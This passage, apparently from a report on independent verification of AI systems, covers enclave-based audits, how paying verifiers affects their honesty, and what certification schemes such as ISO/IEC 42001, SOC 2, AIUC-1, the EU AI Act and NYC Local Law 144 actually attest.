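*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for testing AI models this way. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the verifier loads an encrypted test, so neither sees what the other loaded. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, together with fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later asks a question, an enclave checks that the model it is running matches the one in the log and stops if it doesn't. The answer comes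 with signed evidence of which model produced it and how that model scored on the test.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times as much as the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. If a conversation takes 2,000 tokens, 30,000 test conversations would cost about $3,500 instead of $72. A single machine would need more than a year to run them, though a verifier could use many at once. That price is affordable for a single test, but running the bank's 5,000 daily conversations in enclaves would cost $580 a day instead of $12. The researchers think graphics processors with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost.

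These figures come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers had to compress to fit. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model. A developer could prove that it had made the compressed model from the full one, but the bank would still have to assume that both leak equally rarely. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack such chips. Running the test on several makers' chips makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one chip could then expose the model.

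Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. As *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the company running the model sends each answer with a mathematical proof that the model produced it. The customer can check the proof without learning anything about the model's weights. If the developer has committed to a particular set of weights beforehand, the proof can show that the model in use is the one that was tested. But Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs, which makes it impractical for a busy customer-service agent built on a large model.

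Either method could show that the developer is running the model the verifier tested, but not whether the bank's customer records have changed since the test or whether the test was a good one. For example, a verifier could run the original tau-bench tasks in an enclave and publish valid proof that the agent never opened the wrong account. Someone would still have to notice that no two customers in the test shared a name and zip code, so the test never checked whether the agent could tell such customers apart.

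## Who pays the verifier, and what that does to its reports

Signed proof that a verifier ran a test is of little use if the verifier had a reason to choose an easy one. The argument's fourth premise is that verifiers report their findings truthfully. In most industries, the company being examined chooses and pays the verifier, so a verifier can lose a customer by giving an unwelcome report.

Leniency also hurts careful developers. In the hypothetical market used earlier, buyers valued a careful system at 100 and a careless one at 60, and 40% of sellers were careful. If every seller applies for a certificate, and the verifier passes all the careful systems and half of the careless ones, only about 57% of certified systems are careful. Buyers who know this will pay about 83. A careful seller spends 80 on its system and 5 on verification, so it loses about 2 on each sale.

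### The parts of independence

A verifier can be independent of a developer in one respect and dependent on it in another.

| Question | What a developer could do if it controls the answer |
|---|---|
| Who selects the verifier? | Hire the candidate most likely to be lenient |
| Who pays? | Withhold next year's contract after a bad report |
| Who sets the scope? | Leave out the riskiest systems |
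| Who may publish? | Cut or bury unwelcome findings |
| What other business do the two do together? | Threaten a contract worth more than the audit |

A developer can limit what a verifier publishes even when it doesn't pay the verifier, as METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

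Evaluators have proposed their own minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on the findings. A fixed fee would meet that last condition even if the developer had chosen the evaluator. The White House accord of September 2026 is looser. It asks developers to bring in outside assessors, but Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells such assessments, points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest.

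### Why a paid verifier may be lenient

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine can favour those companies without realising it. When such an auditor is unsure whether a fault is serious, they have a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

A verifier's need to protect its reputation counters the incentive to pass clients that should fail. Suppose each client is worth $1 million in future profit to a verifier, and a failing report has a 60% chance of driving the client away. An honest failing report then costs the verifier $600,000 on average. If it passes the client instead and the error comes to light, buyers stop trusting its certificates and all its clients leave.

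| Number of clients | Chance that the error comes to light | Expected cost of leniency | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | $2 million | Honesty |
| 20 | 2% | $400,000 | Leniency |
| 3 | 10% | $300,000 | Leniency |

Reputation keeps this verifier honest only if its errors are often discovered and it has many clients to lose. A hospital may notice missing drug names within weeks, but a weak safeguard against a rare catastrophe could go unnoticed for years. The example also assumes that buyers punish leniency. If buyers don't notice leniency, a reputation for it may attract clients.

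Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating for a package of loans from one agency could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

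Other business with a client can matter more to an auditor than the audit fee. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company whose accounts it audited. According to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still hire and pay their auditors.

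### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more truthful comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year trial of a different system, which they report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

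The old system already had safeguards. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, with four changes:

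- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

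A 20% chance of a repeat check at each plant is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have an 89% chance of a repeat check on at least one of them.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants audited under it. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

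The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, though suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% fall. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Truthful reports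 therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges to start colluding.

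In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice over who audits whom. Plants now pay a fixed price for their audits. Evidently, a company can pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee.

AI lacks some of the conditions that helped in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms were available and the colleges could measure the same chimney with the same instruments. Paying for accuracy requires a reliable second measurement like that. A second verifier of an AI system could rerun a benchmark if the developer kept the tested version, but two experts might honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

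### Certificates that attracted the wrong sites

A lenient certificate can be worse than useless if it appeals most to those with something to hide. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied privacy seals that websites paid for and displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor. That company's software signed up with disposable email addresses to count junk mail and installed downloads to look for spyware.

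Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% proved untrustworthy, more than twice the rate of 2.5% among sites without one. The pattern persisted when Edelman allowed for popularity and looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. It also seems to have developed over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by this measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were.

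Edelman blames weak checks and how TRUSTe earned its money. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and it collected up to $7,999 a year from a site it certified but nothing from one it refused. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be right, since a site can improve and still be worse than average. SiteAdvisor also penalised practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending a lot of email. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study is better evidence that visitors misunderstood the seal than that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

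A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy, though that is too few to be sure that its seal identified better sites. BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly, so payment by the client does not always make a certificate unreliable. But this thoroughness limited its business. It had a backlog of applications, reported only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

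### How these pressures apply to AI

A verifier that specialises in the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients. Even if they don't pay it, it can depend on them for access. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model, which may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing their access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

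A verifier that depends on a developer does not always agree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. Outsiders still can't tell what a verifier softened or chose not to investigate.

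Donations replace some client fees but may create other ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many evaluation groups share donors and staff with one another and with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for asking whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about recent jobs or pending offers. METR correctly answered "No" to this question about its Anthropic assessment while one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed those talks although the question did not require it.

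A verifier can also have ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. None of these cases shows that anyone changed a finding.

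Verifiers that also sell advice or software have a further conflict. Desai's example is a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them, so reporting a flaw would mean criticising its own work. Many firms could face this conflict, since few of Britain's AI assurance suppliers specialise in assurance. Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that the two worked together to create an evaluation practice. To apply the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business, an outsider would need to know what else the two companies buy from each other.

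### Other ways to pay

| Arrangement | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | $10–50 million per large developer in one proposal | Companies can leave a voluntary fund |
| Assignment by a separate body | Administration, and time for each new verifier to learn about the company | Few verifiers are qualified, and companies may gain influence over the body |
| Payment by insurers | Higher premiums | Insurers care mainly about losses they cover |
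| Payment by buyers | Small for each buyer if many share it | Each buyer can wait for others to pay |
| Public funding | Tens of millions a year for a national institute | Budgets and political priorities change |
| Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Little money, but fewer available experts | The client still chooses and pays |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover a year of auditing at the highest assurance levels. Making the commitment last is difficult. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

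Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions to the fund compulsory. Under their plan, verifiers submit proposals, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms chooses among the technically adequate ones. A developer can object that the chosen verifier is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, but cannot pick another. The fund pays for completed stages of work whatever the result, and pays nothing extra for finding more faults, since that would reward exaggeration. The plan requires legislation and enough qualified verifiers to give the committee a real choice.

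In Britain, the financial regulator can order an independent review of a bank or other firm. The firm pays for the review, but either the regulator or the firm can appoint the reviewer. An AI regulator with similar powers could let developers arrange routine checks and appoint the verifier itself when it suspected a problem.

Insurers and buyers have more reason than developers to want an accurate report. But an insurer may not care about harm above its policy limit, and buyers have trouble sharing the bill. A $1 million audit split among 1,000 hospitals would cost each only $1,000, but any hospital could refuse to contribute and still read the published result.

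Governments can pay for checks that no customer would buy. Britain's AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Public and industry money can also be combined. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its research and review committees separate from its sponsors. Verifiers could still face political pressure, particularly if a government wants its own country's developers to succeed.

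Disclosure and cooling-off periods are the easiest to introduce. Medical and scientific journals already ask about past interests, and *PNAS* asks about the previous four years. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but these could keep many of the best-qualified people out of a small profession. Compulsory rotation means that each new verifier has to learn how the company works. In Gujarat, false reports were common even though the old rules required rotation.

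### The case for letting developers pay

Even Kalkar and colleagues think developers should pay for verification, because developers create the risks and profit from the products. Letting them choose the verifier as well has practical advantages. It requires no new law, and a developer can hire specialists who know its systems and whom it trusts with its secrets. A developer can also buy a more thorough audit than its rivals have, which matters if verification is to make responsible development profitable. A fund that gave every company the same audit would prevent developers from distinguishing themselves in this way.

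Buyers can also encourage honesty if they learn which verifiers are strict. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old system. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model for AI verification, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives.

Letting the client pay the verifier is easiest to defend for products like the hospital's letter-summarising tool, where a verifier can have many clients and customers will notice common errors. Random repeat checks would make it safer. If an audit costs $30,000 and an independent laboratory fully repeats one in five, the checks add about $6,000 to the average cost of an audit. For catastrophic risks from frontier models, a verifier has few clients and errors may stay hidden, so the case for having someone other than the developer choose the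 verifier is much stronger.

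## What current certificates attest

Under all the main AI certification and audit schemes, companies either pick their own examiner or examine themselves. The schemes otherwise differ widely. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover a company's procedures, and AIUC-1 adds product tests. The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for certain uses of AI, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires statistics about hiring tools.

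A vendor can hold several certificates at once. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. If the vendor of the hospital's letter-summarising tool had the same three, the hospital would know a good deal about the vendor but probably not how often the tool leaves out a drug.

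### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a company controls its work with AI. A certifier first reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready. Auditors then interview staff and check that the company follows its own procedures. This second stage typically takes one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The company must correct any breaches of the standard before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years, with shorter "surveillance" audits in the second and third years.

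The standard requires a company to decide which AI risks it will accept, but largely lets the company set the acceptable level. Suppose that before each release, the hospital's vendor requires staff to measure how many letters leave out a drug, and lets a manager approve the version if fewer than 5% do. A version with a 4% error rate would pass. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the vendor had identified the risk, measured it and followed its rule, even if the hospital considered one error in 25 letters dangerous.

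The company also proposes the certificate's scope. A vendor might have one product line certified and not another, so the hospital should check that the scope includes the tool it is buying. The hospital can read the scope on the certificate, but the audit report normally stays with the vendor.

Companies often describe the certificate in broader terms. In *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page about its own certification, the software company Genesys links the certificate to controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". The accountancy firm BDO goes further, claiming in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that the standard's requirements "help ensure an AI system is fair, transparent, secure, and accountable". Good management may well make a system fairer, but a buyer could easily take this to mean that someone had tested the system for fairness.

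### ISO/IEC 42006: rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor who can inspect a factory's paperwork may not recognise a badly designed AI test. ISO says auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier is competent.

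The standard also limits what certifiers may sell. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces the relevant clauses in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). A certifier may not give a client company-specific advice. Before the audit, it may look at the client's arrangements only to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. These rules stop certifiers from assessing controls they helped to design.

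Certification began before these rules existed. Sensiba, an American accountancy firm, reports that the US accreditor ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. BSI, which both publishes British standards and certifies companies, had already certified KPMG Australia when it released the new standard. The first certifiers worked under general rules for auditing management systems, so a hospital that receives an early certificate could ask whether the certifier has since met the newer requirements. Certifiers are still entering the market, and CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported a new one in July.

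Neither standard requires the certifier to test a model. ISO/IEC 42006 can make two certifiers more likely to agree about a company's management, but two equally well-managed companies can still sell products of very different quality.

### SOC 2: whether a company's controls work

Many business customers already ask software suppliers for SOC 2, an older American scheme in which a licensed accountant examines the controls a company uses to protect its information systems. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Only security is compulsory, so the hospital would need to check whether its vendor had also included privacy.

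In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on specific controls but does not guarantee that the company has no security problems, according to the Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*. Strictly speaking, the report is not a certification. A Type 1 report covers how well the company designed its controls as of a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Most companies renew the report annually.

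Companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. These reports give more detail than an ISO certificate. A Type 2 report describes the system and lists the accountant's tests and their results, so the hospital could see which controls had failed.

But the accountant tests the company's controls rather than the quality of its AI. To check a rule that a manager must approve every software update, the accountant might pick 25 of the year's updates and check whether each was approved. If all 25 were, the control worked, even if one of those updates made the tool miss more drugs. A buyer could also take the name "processing integrity" to mean that the tool's summaries are accurate, when the accountant may only have checked that the software processed every letter and returned the result to the right person.

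AICPA's October 2026 draft would add AI to the criteria explicitly, with new points on AI governance, monitoring of models, manipulation through prompts, "poisoned" training data and risks from automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. In November AICPA also opened a consultation on how companies should describe their systems in a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

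The new AI material consists of "points of focus", which under the existing criteria are guidance on what to consider rather than separate requirements. If that doesn't change, two companies could both get clean reports in 2028 even if their AI had received very different amounts of attention, and customers would have to read the reports to see the difference.

### AIUC-1: tests of an AI agent

AIUC-1 comes closer to examining the product itself. AIUC, the start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Among other things, a company must have a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review. It must also have third parties test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, such as dangerous advice, bias and deception, and for outputs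 outside the agent's intended role, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

Certification begins with choosing which agents to assess. AIUC then helps the company find and fix gaps, tests the agent, and has an auditor collect evidence and write a report. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The certificate lasts a year if the company keeps up the quarterly tests, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, a customer-service software company that holds the certificate.

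Quarterly testing is an advantage over schemes in which auditors return only once a year. Security specialist Lenny Zeltser recommends in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

In August 2026, KPMG became the first of the Big Four accountancy firms to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. KPMG (2026) named Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, earned the certificate in November.

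A buyer might read too much into a certificate such as KPMG's, which covers a single platform, aIQ Capture. A client who uses another KPMG agent learns nothing about that agent from the certificate. The platform went through more than 900 tests, including attempts to make it invent facts or follow malicious instructions. The tests covered several kinds of failure, and KPMG did not announce how many the platform failed. If all 900 had instead been independent tests of the same kind of failure, and the platform had passed every one, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.3%. Because many of the tests were deliberately difficult, even full results would not show how often the platform fails in ordinary work.

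Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Some safety and society controls cover matters of judgement, and documents alone can be enough to satisfy them.

One of those controls concerns catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. According to CompliancePoint, a company can meet it by documenting its safeguards. That may be reasonable for a customer-service agent built on another developer's model, since the model's developer is better placed to test for such dangers. But an AIUC-1 certificate does not necessarily mean that someone has attacked those safeguards and found that they held.

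AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser calls this the most consequential concern about the scheme and compares it to the credit rating agencies' dependence on the companies they rated. AIUC's insurance business gives it some reason to be strict, though Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes AIUC's stake as commission on a partner insurer's policies. AIUC also helps clients close gaps, and a certifier working under ISO/IEC 42006 could not give a client that kind of tailored advice.

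Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. Having more auditors gives vendors more choice and may lower prices, but it also makes it easier for a vendor to shop for a lenient one.

In October 2026 AIUC and the more established AICPA announced an assurance certification that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is still in a pilot phase and is expected to launch fully in early 2027.

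Combining the two schemes makes sense because they have different gaps. SOC 2 can show whether a vendor controls access to patients' letters, while AIUC-1 can show whether an attacker can trick the vendor's agent into revealing them. AICPA's involvement also gives AIUC-1 some authority beyond AIUC's own. However, AICPA represents the accountants who would sell the service, and "business risk" is narrower than risk to the public.

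### The EU AI Act: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act imposes legal requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as selecting job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams, as well as AI in some products that European safety law already covers. Before selling such a system, its developer must carry out a "conformity assessment" against the Act's requirements for risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

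For most of the listed purposes, the developer checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts the CE mark on it. No outsider has to test the system first, although authorities can investigate later. ISO and IEC call this self-assessment a first-party check.

Some assessments involve an outside examiner, called a notified body. National authorities designate these bodies, and the developer usually chooses among them. A developer of a remote biometric identification system, for example, needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing checks, which often require a notified body. A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed purposes and up to five for regulated products. A substantial modification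 requires a new assessment, whether the first one was internal or external.

On most high-risk AI systems, the CE mark will mean only that the developer has declared the system compliant. Buyers may well misread it, because people often take the mark as a sign that an official laboratory has approved a product. When a notified body has taken part, its identification number appears next to the mark, so a careful buyer can tell the difference.

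Much depends on how the developer classifies its system. If the hospital's tool only shortens letters for clerks, it may not be high-risk. If the vendor markets it as a way to help doctors choose treatments, it may be a medical device that a notified body must assess. Even for a listed purpose, the developer makes the initial decision and can conclude that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. It has to document its reasoning.

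None of these assessments is compulsory yet. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments made that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a vendor that advertises a system as "EU AI Act certified" is probably relying on a private scheme or its own reading of the law.

Late standards were a major reason for the delay. The Act's requirements are general. For instance, it demands an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into technical rules called harmonised standards, and a developer that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline. When the European Commission proposed the delay that November, it also cited national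 governments' slow progress in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act depends on.

A vendor that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work the EU AI Act requires, but the certificate gives it no presumption of compliance. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI in pursuit of its own objectives, whereas the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights from a particular product. European standards bodies have therefore been writing a separate standard for quality management under the Act.

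Developers of general-purpose models have different duties under the Act and do not need a conformity certificate for their models. The developer of the language model inside the hospital's tool could therefore meet all its obligations without a notified body examining the model.

### Local Law 144: a mandate that employers can escape

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants that they use the tool.

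The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can use a tool with a ratio of 0.3 if it publishes the figure, though it might break other laws against discrimination.

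*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the best-known attempt to find out what employers did. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job applicant might. The researchers checked the students' findings and also wrote to the employers.

| | Employers | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
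| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both. The other 380 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. When an employer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or has no duty to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance".

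The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Suppose two employers lease the same tool. One gives its score 40% of the weight, and an interview and past experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't need one. An applicant can't see the weights, and the second employer could reject nearly all the same people as the first.

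The researchers list seven reasons why they might find no report from an employer. The employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was outside the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have paid for an audit and kept the result private. It might have sent the report directly to applicants or put it somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

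A job applicant who finds no audit does not know whether there was anything to audit, so silence does not count against an employer as it does against Milgrom's salesman.

Employers with poor results also had good reason not to publish. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that figure. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Employers may therefore have published mainly favorable results, though the researchers could not prove this.

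An applicant could learn little about a particular employer even from a published audit. The rules let employers that use the same tool pool their data, and some posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 employers had only 13 different reports. Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data. They omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups, which already face discrimination.

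The study took place only a few months after enforcement began and mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send later in the process. But an audit of DCWP's enforcement, which the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025, found that the city had missed likely violations. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

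DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies. DCWP has relied on complaints to start investigations, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used it. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

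Better enforcement would help with employers that are clearly covered, but an employer could still avoid the law by giving the score a little less weight. A rule covering every tool that scores applicants would be harder to avoid. If vendors had to publicly register those tools and their audits, applicants and regulators could also see which audits were missing.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What the examiner checks | Who examines | How often | What outsiders can see |
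|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's AI management, against the standard | A certifier the company hires | Every three years, with annual surveillance | The certificate and its scope |
| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems, against AICPA's criteria | A licensed accountant the company hires | Usually every year | Little, though customers can often read the report in confidence |
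| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards, against AIUC's standard | AIUC and an auditor the company chooses | Every year, with tests every quarter | The certificate, and more if the vendor shares its report |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The system and its documents, against the law | Usually the developer, sometimes a notified body | Before sale and after substantial changes | The declaration and the CE mark |
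| Local Law 144 | Selection rates by sex and ethnicity, with no pass mark | An auditor the employer hires | Every year | A summary with the impact ratios, if the employer posts it |

The two legal schemes in the table aim directly to protect people who are not part of the sale, such as job applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider how their AI affects individuals and society, but it lets them decide how much harm is acceptable. SOC 2 and AIUC-1 mostly concern problems that business customers already worry about, such as leaks and unreliable answers.

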